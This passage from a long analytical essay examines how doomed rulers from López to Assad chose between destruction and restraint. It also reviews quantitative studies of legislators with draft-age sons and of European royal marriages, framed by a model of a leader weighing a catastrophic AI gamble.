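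Urquiza stayed loyal to Argentina, the Paraguayan offensive failed, and in April 1866 the allies crossed into Paraguay. López then began to offer talks. He proposed a meeting with the allied commanders that September, but the Brazilian general refused to shake his hand and left before the discussion began. The year before, Brazil's emperor, Pedro II, had forbidden any meeting with López and told his officers to reject every peace proposal. American offers to mediate failed for the same reason. The capital, Asunción, fell in January 1869. López fought on in the countryside with an army made up mostly of old men and boys, until Brazilian troops caught and killed him on March 1, 1870.

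Scholars still dispute the scale of the losses. Whigham and Potthast, in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, analyzed a newly discovered census from 1870 and concluded that the old stories of a steep population loss were basically right. Their figures imply that Paraguay lost 60 to 69 percent of its people. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations about “New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War”*, replied that officials took that census in the chaos just after the war and probably missed many people. He preferred a count of about 221,000 from January 1873, which puts the loss at 43 to 52 percent.

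Weisiger attributes the war's length to how differently the two main allies, Argentina and Brazil, understood López. Argentina's leaders wanted to annex Paraguay, so they understood why he was fighting and were willing to negotiate with him. Brazil's leaders had no such plan, so they could not understand his claim of self-defense. They concluded that he was aggressive by nature and that no agreement with him could last. After the war, Brazil took only the limited territory it had claimed and then helped Paraguay resist Argentina's larger demands.

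This comparison is persuasive because both allies were fighting the same leader in the same war. It also fits the timing of López's offers. He made them when he was already losing, and a leader with nothing to gain from peace would have had little reason to do so. Historians have questioned whether the offers were sincere, and some think he was only playing for time. Weisiger replies that López was willing to consider a range of terms as long as they left Paraguay independent.

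But Brazil's war aims do not explain everything López did. The Brazilians mainly wanted him gone. Weisiger says they considered the war unfinished as long as López remained in Paraguay, and that their hostility to the country all but vanished once he and his circle were gone. López might therefore have saved many lives by leaving when his capital fell, if not earlier, but he stayed for nearly fourteen more months.

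Little survives in his own words to explain that choice. He may have been unable to imagine the country without him, or indifferent to what the fighting was doing to it. More charitably, he may have thought Paraguay would disappear if he left. The allies had agreed in a secret treaty that each could take all the land it claimed, and he could not have known that Brazil would hold back. In the model's terms, he may have put the nation's chance of surviving defeat, *d*, so low that fighting on seemed patriotic. Paraguay did survive, as a much smaller nation.

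López had no worse weapon in reserve, so there is no restraint to explain in his case.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

On October 26, 1962, while American ships were blockading Cuba over the Soviet nuclear missiles there, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought an air strike on particular targets was most likely, and a full invasion less likely but possible.

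Castro's proposal applied only if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it. In that case, he wrote in *Fidel Castro's Letter*, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". He added that the solution would be harsh and terrible, but there would be no other. The wording is milder in *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), a translation of the copy in the Russian archives, where he says only that the moment would be right for "considering the elimination of such a danger". Neither version contains the words "launch a nuclear attack", but it is hard to see what else he could have meant.

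Khrushchev first replied two days later, after reaching an agreement with President Kennedy. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (Khrushchev, 1962), he reported that the United States had promised not to invade and advised Castro to "show patience, restraint, and more restraint". He did not mention the nuclear proposal. In another letter on October 30, he said that Castro had proposed a nuclear first strike and that the resulting war would have killed huge numbers of people, especially Cubans.

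The next day Castro wrote that he had not suggested that the Soviet Union start a war, because an invasion of Cuba with Soviet troops stationed there would already have been an attack on both countries. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he said he had taken it for granted that an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear. But when the American journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him in 2010 whether his advice still seemed logical, he answered that, knowing what he now knew, it had not been worth it.

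Castro was 36 and firmly in power, so he was not doomed as Hitler was. He told Khrushchev that he would keep hoping for peace until the last moment, and he was describing what ought to happen if ruin came. He recommended nuclear war in that case because he wanted the Soviet Union and its cause to outlast the United States, and he was prepared to lose Cuba for that. He was not indifferent to what came afterward or, as far as anyone can tell, spiteful. He may also have wanted to strengthen the resolve of an ally who he feared was about to give in, though nothing in the letter proves it.

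However, he did not control the warheads. Khrushchev could have acted on the proposal, but he had far more to lose by doing so because American retaliation would have hit Soviet cities.

### Saddam Hussein in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out the following February. American forces later captured many Iraqi documents and recordings of Saddam's meetings, so his private reasoning is better documented than that of the other three leaders. Kevin Woods, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, used these records to write a long study of the war from the Iraqi side.

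In *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, Woods (2008) reports that Saddam did not think he was finished. In November 1990 he told his advisers that Iraq could win by holding out longer than its enemies. On the morning of February 24, 1991, when the coalition's ground offensive began, he was still exchanging letters with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about a negotiated withdrawal. The attack stunned his inner circle, but he stayed in power for another twelve years.

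Iraq planned to destroy the oil wells long before its defeat. GulfLINK (1995), a US Defense Department collection of Gulf War papers, includes a captured Iraqi sabotage plan dated August 31, 1990, less than a month after the invasion. The plan reads like routine engineering. Named officers and their deputies were to guard particular wells, inspect the charges daily and hold drills without the ignition devices. Nobody could connect those devices until the commander gave the order. The officers were to destroy the wells closest to the enemy first, then work back in the direction of the retreat.

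Saddam had several uses for the oil. He had scientists test whether smoke from burning oil could hide troops and important buildings from aircraft, and he was pleased with the results. The wider scheme, Project Tariq, also included oil-filled trenches in front of the Iraqi lines and a plan to pump crude into the Gulf from five tankers. An American army report in GulfLINK (1996) described the rigged wells as hostages, which the Iraqis apparently meant to blow up selectively instead of all at once. This suggests the wells had some value as a threat.

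Saddam approved the project, but he didn't necessarily choose when the fires began. According to Woods, two corps commanders in Kuwait had the authority to begin demolitions without asking anyone. On February 22 an American spokesman announced that more than 140 wells were burning. The news reached President George H. W. Bush while he was discussing a French proposal to delay the ground offensive by 72 hours, and it ended the discussion. The fires thus helped prevent the deal Saddam was seeking.

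On the 24th, an aide mentioned to Saddam that he had publicly denied that Iraq was destroying the oilfields. Saddam corrected him, saying that any fields Iraq had hit were "legitimate military targets, in order to cause diversions". He said this in a private meeting, which makes it more credible than a broadcast. But a diversion hardly required fires on the scale that followed. MEED's *Al-Awada/Al-Tameer oil field fires* reports that 605 to 732 wells burned, consuming four to six million barrels of oil a day. Woods calls the destruction part revenge and part military tactic, which seems fair.

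### The chemical weapons that Iraq held back

Saddam could have done far worse. Woods cites an Iraqi memorandum about moving weapons out of a single storage complex, which held 1,232 aircraft bombs and 13,000 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and 8,320 rockets filled with nerve agent. In January 1991 Saddam told his advisers that he wanted chemical and biological warheads ready for use by the 15th, and named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the Israeli cities as targets. But he said he would use the weapons "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity", and they stayed in storage.

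Researchers working from the same captured records disagree about why. Woods finds no document that gives the reason, but thinks the most plausible one is that Saddam feared the coalition's threats of severe retaliation. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played a minimal role in keeping Iraq from using such weapons against Israel. Speakers at a 2010 forum, reported in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, took a middle position, saying that deterrence had worked but had come from several sources. They added that technical problems could not fully explain Iraq's restraint, since Iraq had successfully fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

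*Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) argues that Saddam Hussein was saving his chemical weapons to defend his regime. After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used them during the Gulf War because its sovereignty had not been threatened. The paper points out that President George H. W. Bush had written a letter threatening severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields, and Saddam's army burned the oilfields anyway. Saddam may never have seen the letter, because his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to deliver it.

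The burning of the oilfields is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because Iraq faced unequal threats over the oilfields and chemical weapons. Secretary of State James Baker had also told Aziz in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate the regime. A ruler who wanted above all to stay in power could reasonably have decided that nerve gas might bring an army to Baghdad but burning wells would not. Testimony conflicts on whether Saddam understood the warning. Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes Baker as saying that Saddam recalled its substance years later. According to Buch and Sagan, however, Saddam told his interrogators that he had not known the threats had anything to do with chemical weapons.

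The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that captured Iraqi officers unanimously said that Iraq had never intended to use chemical weapons and that their divisions had received none. The recordings show that the first claim was wrong, but the second may well be true, since Saddam's weapons chief told him that the chemical warheads were at air bases.

On most of these accounts, Saddam was protecting his own rule, and none of them depends on his having cared about the people the weapons would have killed. His restraint in 1991 therefore doesn't show what he would have done if he had been doomed. One hint comes from the same January meeting, where he told his advisers that he would leave an order in case he died. They were to wait for someone else's voice, accept the order from that person and attack their targets. Buch and Sagan see this as preparation in case a strike killed him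 in Baghdad.

A promise of revenge can deter a leader's enemies from killing him only if they know about it, and Saddam's was secret. It might still have helped his regime's survivors if the war continued after his death. He may also simply have wanted his enemies to suffer if they killed him.

### Motives and subordinates

Hitler comes closest to acting from spite, based on remarks reported by Speer, but the case for indifference is stronger. The demolition of German bridges had a military purpose, as did at least the planning for the Kuwaiti oil well fires, though revenge probably increased the number of wells burned. Castro's proposal came from devotion to a cause. López's motive is the hardest to classify. His war began as a defense of Paraguay's independence, but in its last fourteen months, his devotion to the country is hard to distinguish from indifference to its people.

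None of these leaders was certain of his own ruin while holding a working means of killing on an enormous scale, so their cases can't show what a leader in that position would do. Only Hitler and, by the end, López faced certain ruin. López had no weapon of mass destruction, and Hitler could barely deliver the one he had. Saddam had such weapons but also had a future to protect. Castro had no warheads of his own, and the invasion never came.

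In Germany, subordinates largely decided how much destruction took place. Speer needed the cooperation of plant managers, railway officials and party functionaries, and he testified that asking for it was less dangerous than one might think. By 1945, he said, any reasonable man was glad to support a reasonable measure if somebody else took responsibility for it. He and the commander of an army group on the eastern front also agreed that the group's troops should bypass Berlin instead of fighting for it. The plan only partly succeeded, because men with special authority from Hitler brought one division into the city.

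Subordinates can also make things worse. The Iraqi corps commanders who could start the fires on their own authority helped ruin their leader's last chance of a ceasefire. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev scolded Castro for shooting down an American reconnaissance plane, but Soviet officers on the island had fired the missile without permission from Moscow. Some subordinates are simply enthusiastic. The commander of Iraq's missile force recorded that on February 21, 1991, he let his fourth-grade son press the button to launch a Scud.

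Leaders know that their orders may not be carried out, and some prepare for this. The captains of Saddam's oil tankers had instructions to release their cargo when told to, "without any discussion or arguments". He also gave a trusted bodyguard a separate radio and telephone network for reaching the missile commander, with its own code words. A ruler who could give such work to an AI system would rely on fewer people to obey.

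## Historical cases of leaders who held back

The motives of rulers who give up without a final act of destruction are as hard to determine as those of rulers who destroy things as they fall. A leader may hold back out of concern for others, but also because he has a refuge abroad, his army has stopped obeying, or he can't decide what to do. The same four questions about belief, means, private records and other explanations therefore apply to Emperor Hirohito of Japan, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi of Iran and President Bashar al-Assad of Syria. Each surrendered or gave up power when he could have tried to fight on.

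### Hirohito and the throne

By July 1945 Japan had almost no oil or navy left. Bix (2005), in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy*, counts sixty-four cities that American bombing had largely or partly destroyed. On July 26 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, which left the emperor's future open. Hirohito had reason to fear for his throne and perhaps for his life.

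He had no weapon like the atomic bomb, but he could have let the army carry out Ketsu Go, its plan for a decisive battle against American invaders on the home islands. Some officers were willing to see the whole country destroyed in that battle. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) quotes the diary of the army's deputy chief of staff, Kawabe Torashiro, who wrote on August 9 of having all the Japanese people perish "with the homeland as their deathbed pillow".

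Japan's leaders agreed that they had to save the *kokutai*, usually translated as "national polity", but disagreed about what the word meant. According to Bix, the military chiefs understood it as the emperor's supreme command, through which they controlled the armed forces. For Hirohito it meant the survival of the dynasty with himself on the throne.

At first, this concern prolonged the war. On June 8 a conference in the emperor's presence narrowed Japan's war aims to preserving the national polity and defending the homeland. Shoji, in *The Japanese Termination of War in WW II*, explains that the cabinet saw this as a step towards peace, since Japan could now stop fighting once the throne was safe. But the army concluded that only a heavy blow against the invaders would make the throne safe.

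Hirohito had long tended to side with the army. The National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* recounts that through May he believed Japan had to win a major victory before making any move towards peace, and that he urged a new offensive in China. After Okinawa fell in June, he pressed his commanders to accept the idea of an early peace, but he proposed nothing to the countries Japan was fighting. His government hoped instead that the Soviet Union, still neutral, would mediate and get it better terms. Around the end of July, according to The Japan Times (2014), he sent an envoy to several shrines to pray for the enemy's "crushing defeat". Hasegawa adds that on July 30 Hirohito was worried above all about the safety of the imperial regalia, the three sacred treasures that symbolize the dynasty's right to rule. In the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima, American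 fire raids killed more than 10,000 Japanese.

Then surrender began to look safer for the throne than delay. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, and early on August 9 Soviet troops invaded Manchuria. The invasion ended hope of mediation, and no one expected a communist occupier to keep an emperor. Prime Minister Suzuki warned on August 13 that if Japan waited, the Soviet Union would also take the northern island of Hokkaido, and that Japan had to end the war while it could still deal with the United States. Officials also feared a revolution at home. Navy Minister Yonai told a confidant that this fear was his main reason for wanting peace. He called the bombs and the Soviet attack a godsend because they let the government end the war without admitting how much it feared its own people.

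### The conferences of August 9–10 and August 14

The six members of the Supreme War Council met on the morning of August 9 and split evenly over the terms of surrender. All of them insisted on preserving the throne. Three would have surrendered on that condition alone, while the others also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and escape occupation. News of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting but did not break the deadlock. Shortly before midnight the council met again in the palace bomb shelter, where Suzuki asked the emperor to decide, and Hirohito chose to surrender on the single condition.

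According to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington that has published translated accounts of both conferences, Foreign Minister Togo had proposed a narrower condition that protected only the emperor and his household, which would have allowed a constitutional monarchy. Hirohito accepted a much broader version, which ruled out any demand that harmed his "prerogatives" as "a sovereign ruler". He was still trying to keep his powers at the moment of surrender, and the Americans would not agree to that.

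The Allies replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to their supreme commander. This neither guaranteed the throne nor abolished it, and the argument in Tokyo started again. According to *The Emperor informed the imperial family of his decision to surrender*, a brief entry on the timeline website Historydraft, an uncle asked Hirohito on August 12 whether the war would go on if the national polity could not be preserved, and he answered, "Of course." If the story is accurate, his willingness to stop fighting depended on the throne's survival.

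By then Hirohito had come to believe that the national polity would survive. Shoji describes a telegram from the Japanese minister in Sweden, which reached Tokyo on August 13 and cited press reports that Washington had overruled Soviet objections to keeping the emperor. The next day Hirohito told the army minister, Anami, that he was confident he could preserve the polity. Shoji connects this to a 1958 study by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, which argued that a losing side may quit when it feels that its core values will not suffer even if the winner gets its way completely.

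At a conference on August 14, 1945, Hirohito asked his ministers and commanders to accept the American terms. He said he could not bear to let his people suffer any longer, and that Japan could hope to rebuild "as long as some seeds remain". Hitler probably would not have said this in March 1945. However, the account of Hirohito's words comes from Japan's director of information, who wanted to shift the blame for the disaster onto the army.

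Surrender also required people to obey. Officers tried to seize the palace that night and failed. According to Richard Frank, a military historian writing for the National WWII Museum, the commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, at first refused to lay down their arms, and Hirohito had to send personal emissaries to persuade them. Disobedience by subordinates, which had reduced the destruction in Germany, could have prolonged the war in Japan.

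### The bombs, the Soviet attack and the emperor's motive

Historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. The answer bears on Hirohito's motive because the bombs threatened the population most directly, while the Soviet army threatened the monarchy.

Frank gives more weight to the bombs. He points out that Hirohito consistently gave three reasons at the time: he had lost faith in the plan for a last battle, conventional and nuclear bombing was devastating the country, and he feared unrest at home. Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack. The Supreme War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, and on August 7 Togo was still sending urgent telegrams to Moscow about mediation. Hasegawa also finds that the only record of Hirohito citing the atomic bomb at the first conference comes from an officer who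 was not there.

Hirohito's public statements do not settle why he surrendered, because he gave different audiences different reasons. His August 15 broadcast to the population mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union. Two days later, he told the armed forces about the Soviet attack but did not mention the bomb. Frank has a sensible explanation for the difference, which is that Soviet troops, unlike atomic bombs, were a real danger to Japanese units in mainland Asia.

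A private letter Hirohito wrote in September 1945 to his eleven-year-old heir, Akihito, is better evidence. He wrote that Japan had neglected science and underestimated the United States and Britain, but did not mention the Soviet attack. He also said that if the war had continued, he could not have protected the imperial regalia and his people would have died. He expressed concern for both the dynasty and the nation, though he was explaining himself to the son who would succeed him.

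Hirohito's closest adviser, Kido Koichi, later testified that on August 7 the emperor had wanted to end the war whatever happened to his own safety. Hasegawa distrusts this because Kido was trying to portray Hirohito as a benevolent ruler who had saved his people. He argues that the ruling elite was prepared to sacrifice millions more lives for the national polity, and that if the bombs alarmed the men closest to the throne, it was because the devastation might cause a revolt. Bix reaches a similar verdict but concedes that nobody may ever know what Hirohito was thinking, since General MacArthur would not let anyone question the emperor. The writer Masayasu Hosaka, whom McNeill (2025) quotes in *The Showa Emperor repeatedly advocated for the necessity of rearmament*, says Hirohito was neither a warmonger nor a pacifist and would choose war or peace depending on which better protected the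 throne.

Hirohito's concern for the throne is the more convincing explanation because it accounts for both the delay and the surrender. Concern for the population would have favored surrendering months earlier. He may have felt both. Because the throne could not outlast the country, the surrender saved far more people than his own family. In the model's terms, he changed course when he came to think that what he valued was more likely to survive defeat than further fighting. The Americans could probably have led him to do so sooner. Hasegawa thinks an explicit promise of a constitutional monarchy in the American reply might have ended the war on August 11 or 12.

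### Nicholas II and his son

The interests of the ruler, his heir and the dynasty mostly coincided for Hirohito, but for Nicholas II they came into conflict within a single day. In March 1917, after mutinous soldiers had joined the crowds in the capital, Petrograd, his senior generals advised him to abdicate. He agreed to abdicate in favor of his son Alexei, who was twelve and had hemophilia, a disorder that could make a minor injury fatal.

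By the evening he had changed his mind. Two delegates from the Duma, the Russian parliament, came to his train to obtain his abdication. The Presidential Library's *Emperor Nicholas II’s abdication* gives his answer in an English translation that seems to be missing a "not", but the sense is clear enough. He said he expected to have to leave Russia and could not leave behind a son he loved very much, so he was passing the throne to his brother, Grand Duke Michael. The delegates asked him to reconsider. He went into the next compartment and returned twenty minutes later with the text, saying that his decision was "firm and inflexible".

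Nicholas gave the same reason in the manifesto, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abdication Manifesto*: "Not wishing to be separated from our beloved son". He had little to gain by inventing it. A ruler writing for posterity might have preferred a grander reason, though Nicholas also wrote that he was leaving to unite the country and win the war against Germany.

Nicholas's choice was bad for the dynasty. Under Russian law his son Alexei was next in line, and a father had no clear right to renounce the throne for him. Monarchists might have rallied more easily around a sick child with a regent than around Alexei's unprepared uncle Michael. Michael said the next day that he would take the throne only if a future constituent assembly offered it to him, and three centuries of Romanov rule ended. Nicholas did not save his son either, as the Bolsheviks shot the whole family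 in July 1918.

A few days before he abdicated, Nicholas II ordered the army to put down the disorder in Petrograd, and soldiers fired on the crowds. He stopped when his generals would no longer support him, so we can infer little from his abdication about whether he would have spared the population if the army had stayed loyal. It does show that a ruler can put a particular child ahead of the family's claim to power, even under great pressure and with his name in history at stake.

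### The Shah's illness and his memoir

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, faced mass protests through 1978 and left the country on January 16, 1979. He still had a large and well-equipped army, and many of its officers wanted to use it. He was also dying of lymphoma, which French doctors had diagnosed in 1974 and which he kept secret even from his American allies. His eldest son, Reza, turned eighteen in October 1978, and the Shah had long hoped to leave him a secure throne.

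The Shah of Iran explained his restraint in his memoir, *Answer to History* (Pahlavi, 1980). Time's *The Shah's new memoirs feature bitter accusations* quotes the central passage, in which he says he was told that he should have applied martial law more forcefully. He agrees that this would have done Iran less harm than the "bloody anarchy" that followed, but insists that a sovereign "cannot save his throne by spilling the blood of his fellow countrymen".

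Taken at face value, this is the kind of refusal to trade that the model leaves out. He admits that more bloodshed might have led to a better outcome, and says that a king still may not cause it. But he was writing in exile, after the new government had begun executing his officials, and he had every reason to present his failure as a matter of principle.

On September 8, 1978, the Shah's troops fired on demonstrators in Jaleh Square in Tehran and killed dozens at the very least. Soldiers kept shooting protesters through the autumn and winter. But he refused to allow killing on a much larger scale. That restraint made a real difference, though it is a much weaker claim than the one in the memoir.

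Indecision also explains a good deal of the Shah's restraint. In early November he appointed a military government, but he also told the country on television that he had heard the voice of its revolution and would correct past mistakes. A ruler who had settled on either force or concession would hardly have done both at once. The Americans made his indecision worse by giving him conflicting advice. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, favored a crackdown, while the State Department preferred a compromise, and by January American officials were encouraging him to leave Iran.

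The Shah's cancer may have mattered in a way that fits the model. A leader who faces hanging if he loses can save his life by winning, but the Shah could not cure himself by crushing a revolt. At best he would have kept the throne for another year or two (he died in July 1980). Terminal illness leaves a leader with less to lose and less to win, but the Shah still had a stake in the succession. A massacre might have kept the throne in the family for a while, but his son would then have inherited it from the man who ordered the killing. We can't be certain that the Shah reasoned this way, but if he did, concern for his dynasty favored restraint, as it eventually had for Hirohito.

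### Assad's flight to Moscow

Bashar al-Assad is the easiest of the four to explain and the least informative about concern for others. As rebels closed in on Damascus in December 2024, he sought foreign help and then fled. *Assad's final hours in Syria* (Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with people who knew about his last days in power, reports that he assured his military commanders that Russian help was on its way and hid his plans even from his brother and cousins. His wife and three children were already in Moscow, Reuters found. On December 8 he flew to a Russian air base on the coast in a plane with its transponder switched off, and from there to Russia. Two cousins reportedly tried to escape to Lebanon by car, and rebels shot one dead.

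Assad gave up Damascus without a last battle. Nadim Houri, who directs a think tank on Arab politics, told Reuters that Assad had not even rallied his own troops and had "let his supporters face their own fate". He had been willing to kill Syrians. International investigators had found his forces responsible for several chemical attacks earlier in the war. By December 2024 his army was collapsing, so he may have had nobody left to order into battle.

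He also had an excellent alternative, and in the model even an indifferent leader with such an alternative refuses the gamble. He had a powerful protector, his family was already out of the rebels' reach, and he would have lost his way out if he had stayed in Damascus too long. He would have had reason to leave whether he cared about nobody or cared deeply about civilians, so we cannot infer from his departure which was true. The way he left may be better evidence, and it suggests that his concern extended to his wife and children and not much further.

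Eight days later, a statement in his name denied that he had planned to leave and said that Russia had forced him to go when he had meant to keep fighting (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). If that is true, Moscow deserves the credit for the restraint. If it is false, he apparently preferred to be remembered as willing to fight on than as a man who had spared the capital.

### Why famous cases mislead

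The leaders in this section and the previous one are not a random sample. Historians write about López because Paraguay lost so many people, and about Hitler's demolition orders because they were so extreme. A ruler who considers burning the capital but flees instead may leave no record of having considered it.

Historical cases can greatly overstate how often rulers facing ruin choose destruction. Suppose 100 rulers face ruin, of whom 10 choose destruction and 90 leave quietly. If historians write about nine from each group, half of the recorded cases will be destructive, even though the true share is one in ten.

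People can overlook a leader's restraint even when he controlled enormous weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president in December 1991 and handed control of the world's largest nuclear arsenal to Boris Yeltsin, but few people describe this as a case of nuclear restraint. He lost power for good but kept his life and freedom, so he gave up much less by holding back than a leader facing execution would.

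There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. Leaders who care about what happens after them have a reason to settle early, while they still have something to bargain with, and many of them never reach the last desperate week. Those still in power by then would be more reckless than leaders in general. They are also the most likely to face the choice about an AI system.

Other leaders fall too suddenly to choose between restraint and recklessness. Ali Khamenei died on the first day of the war in Iran, according to Time's *‘It’s As If I’m Dreaming’* (2026). American forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in Caracas in January 2026. ABC News' *Maduro declares 'I am innocent' and 'still president' in Manhattan court appearance* (2026) reports that he soon told the court he was "still president". Morales (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro Allegedly Dismissed Warning of U.S. Operation to Capture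 Him*, cites an intelligence report that he had brushed off a warning from his defense minister six days earlier. If so, he may never have believed he was doomed. Neither man's fall is good evidence of restraint or recklessness.

The rulers' lack of means is a harder problem than the gaps in the record. None of the four rulers in this section could have killed everyone, or come close, so they cannot be said to have held back from it. Even a perfect record among better-armed leaders would prove little. Suppose researchers found ten doomed leaders who could have caused a catastrophe, and all ten had refrained. If each had independently had a 25 percent chance of going ahead, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that none would. Ten cases could not safely rule out a risk that high, and there are far fewer than ten in history.

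A fair sample would include every leader who had good reason to expect ruin, regardless of what each did next. The data Goemans used on how rulers lost office could supply many of the names. For each leader, researchers would need to establish when he understood that he was losing, which weapons still worked, and whether anyone had offered him a refuge he could trust. They would have to record what he ordered as well as what happened, because Speer and others made the results of Hitler's orders much milder than the orders themselves. They would also have to count leaders who left no private records as unknown, since treating missing records as evidence of restraint would make the group look kinder than it was. The most useful comparison would be between leaders with similar weapons and chances of exile but different ties to the future, such as rulers with and without living children.

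## Statistical studies of rulers' families, fear of removal and self-image

Nobody has compared doomed leaders with and without children. But economists have made a similar comparison among members of the US Congress, who voted during four wars on whether to draft young men of the same age as their own sons. Other researchers have used large datasets on monarchs, heirs, wartime leaders and presidents to study how family, dynasty, fear of punishment and self-image affect rulers' decisions. These datasets include many leaders whose restraint historians have not written books about, so they are less distorted than a list of famous cases. However, few of the people in them faced ruin, and none was deciding whether to risk human extinction.

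### Legislators with draft-age sons

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin In The Game*, examined whether American politicians were less willing to send soldiers to war when their own sons might be among them. They identified 248 votes on conscription in the House and Senate between 1917 and 1974, which covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. For 140 of these, they could tell which side favored the draft, often from newspaper reports from that week. They then traced the legislators' families through census records, obituaries and other biographical sources. The sample has 2,287 legislators, 5,737 children and 26,373 individual votes.

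McGuirk and colleagues mainly compared legislators who had a draft-age son with legislators who had a draft-age daughter. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so the two groups should vote alike unless the danger to the sons affects their parents' votes. They also adjusted for how many children and how many sons each legislator had, because raising boys might change a person's politics whatever the boys' ages. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had average support of 58 percent.

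The gap was about the same, at 6 to 11 points, when individual legislators were followed as their children moved into or out of the draft ages. That rules out the explanation that fathers of draft-age sons were simply more dovish. On votes unrelated to the draft, these fathers were as hawkish as other legislators.

A legislator who fears for his son might oppose the draft only to keep him at home, or he might learn from that fear what conscription does to families and oppose it for everyone's sake. To tell these motives apart, McGuirk and colleagues looked at what happened when a legislator's youngest son passed the upper age limit. Legislators who had learned about the costs to other families should have kept opposing the draft, but support for it rose by about 12 percentage points within a year, relative to legislators whose youngest daughter had passed the same age. In a separate test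 of legislators with one son, those whose son was just over the limit were almost 19 points more likely to vote for the draft than those whose son was just under it.

McGuirk and colleagues call this self-interest, but because it protects someone else's life, it counts as residual concern by the definitions used here, though of a very narrow kind. Many of these men had recently been afraid for their own sons, yet this did not make them more reluctant to draft other people's sons. This narrowness may not matter much for the AI gamble, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the leader's children whatever their age.

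The strength of this concern is harder to judge. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle. Such a small risk changed a noticeable share of votes, which suggests that the fathers cared a great deal. Some did lose sons, including Edward Pou of North Carolina, whose son died in France in the First World War, and John Murdock of Arizona, whose son died in 1943. But a single vote in a chamber of several hundred members rarely decides anything, so a worried father could vote against the draft without giving up much.

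During the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, possibly because of how they had voted on it. If so, some fathers reduced their chance of staying in power to protect their sons, a smaller version of the sacrifice a doomed leader would have to make. But McGuirk and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations for the pattern.

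Most of the votes did not change. Legislators with a draft-age son still supported conscription 56 percent of the time. Party, ideology and a belief that the country needed soldiers evidently outweighed a small risk to the family in most cases. Even a modest shift can matter in a legislature because many votes are close, which is not true of a ruler who decides alone. McGuirk and colleagues calculate that if every member had had a child exposed to the draft, conscription's supporters would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One of those 30 was the Senate's rejection in 1970 of an amendment that would in effect have ended the draft.

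These legislators were not facing ruin, and most risked nothing worse for themselves than losing a seat. The danger to their sons was about one-fiftieth of the danger in an AI gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Concern for one's children might be much more powerful when the risk is that large, but it would also have to compete with fear for one's own life, which was not a factor for these legislators.

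### Royal relatives and the cost of bargaining

European monarchs often had family on the other side of a possible war. They married their children into rival houses partly to prevent wars or to seal a peace. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) tested whether such marriages helped keep the peace, using family trees and records of wars for Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918.

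Benzell and Cooke's 2018 draft, which covers 865 pairs of countries, finds no consistent link between family ties through living relatives and war when it simply compares how often rulers fought. This is probably because rulers arranged marriages where they most feared a war. A simple comparison can therefore hide the effect of a marriage. Even if a marriage prevented half the wars between two hostile dynasties, they could still fight more often than two distant kingdoms with no quarrel and no marriage.

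Benzell and Cooke studied what happened when a family tie between two rulers broke. They measured how closely the rulers were connected by counting the steps between them through living parents, children, siblings and spouses. A king's daughter who married another king connected the two men in two steps. If she died, the shortest remaining route might take five steps and run through a niece and a grandson. Such deaths mostly came from old age, illness or childbirth, and had nothing to do with whether the two countries were about to fight.

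They found 274 people whose deaths lengthened the chain of family ties between at least one pair of rulers. They left out twelve whose deaths politics might have caused: seven who were assassinated, four who were executed and a duke of Holstein-Gottorp who was killed by a cannonball. After the other deaths, war became more common for about eight years, roughly the time the families needed to rebuild the connection through new marriages.

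The American Economic Association's summary *Family ties* (2021) reports that when two rulers were linked only by their children's marriage to each other and that link disappeared, the chance of war between their countries in any given year rose by 9.5 percentage points. This is the published figure. Most deaths weakened a connection without ending it and had a smaller effect. In the draft, a typical death raised the chance of being at war by 1.65 percentage points, from a base of 4 percent. Wars became more likely both to start and to continue into the next year.

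Deaths of close relatives who did not connect the two rulers had no such effect, so grief or disorder at court probably isn't the explanation. However, war was already somewhat more common in the year or two before a connecting relative died, which casts some doubt on the finding. Benzell and Cooke suggest that a dying relative may have become too ill to act as a go-between, or that chroniclers may have dated wars from earlier skirmishes. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully removes that doubt.

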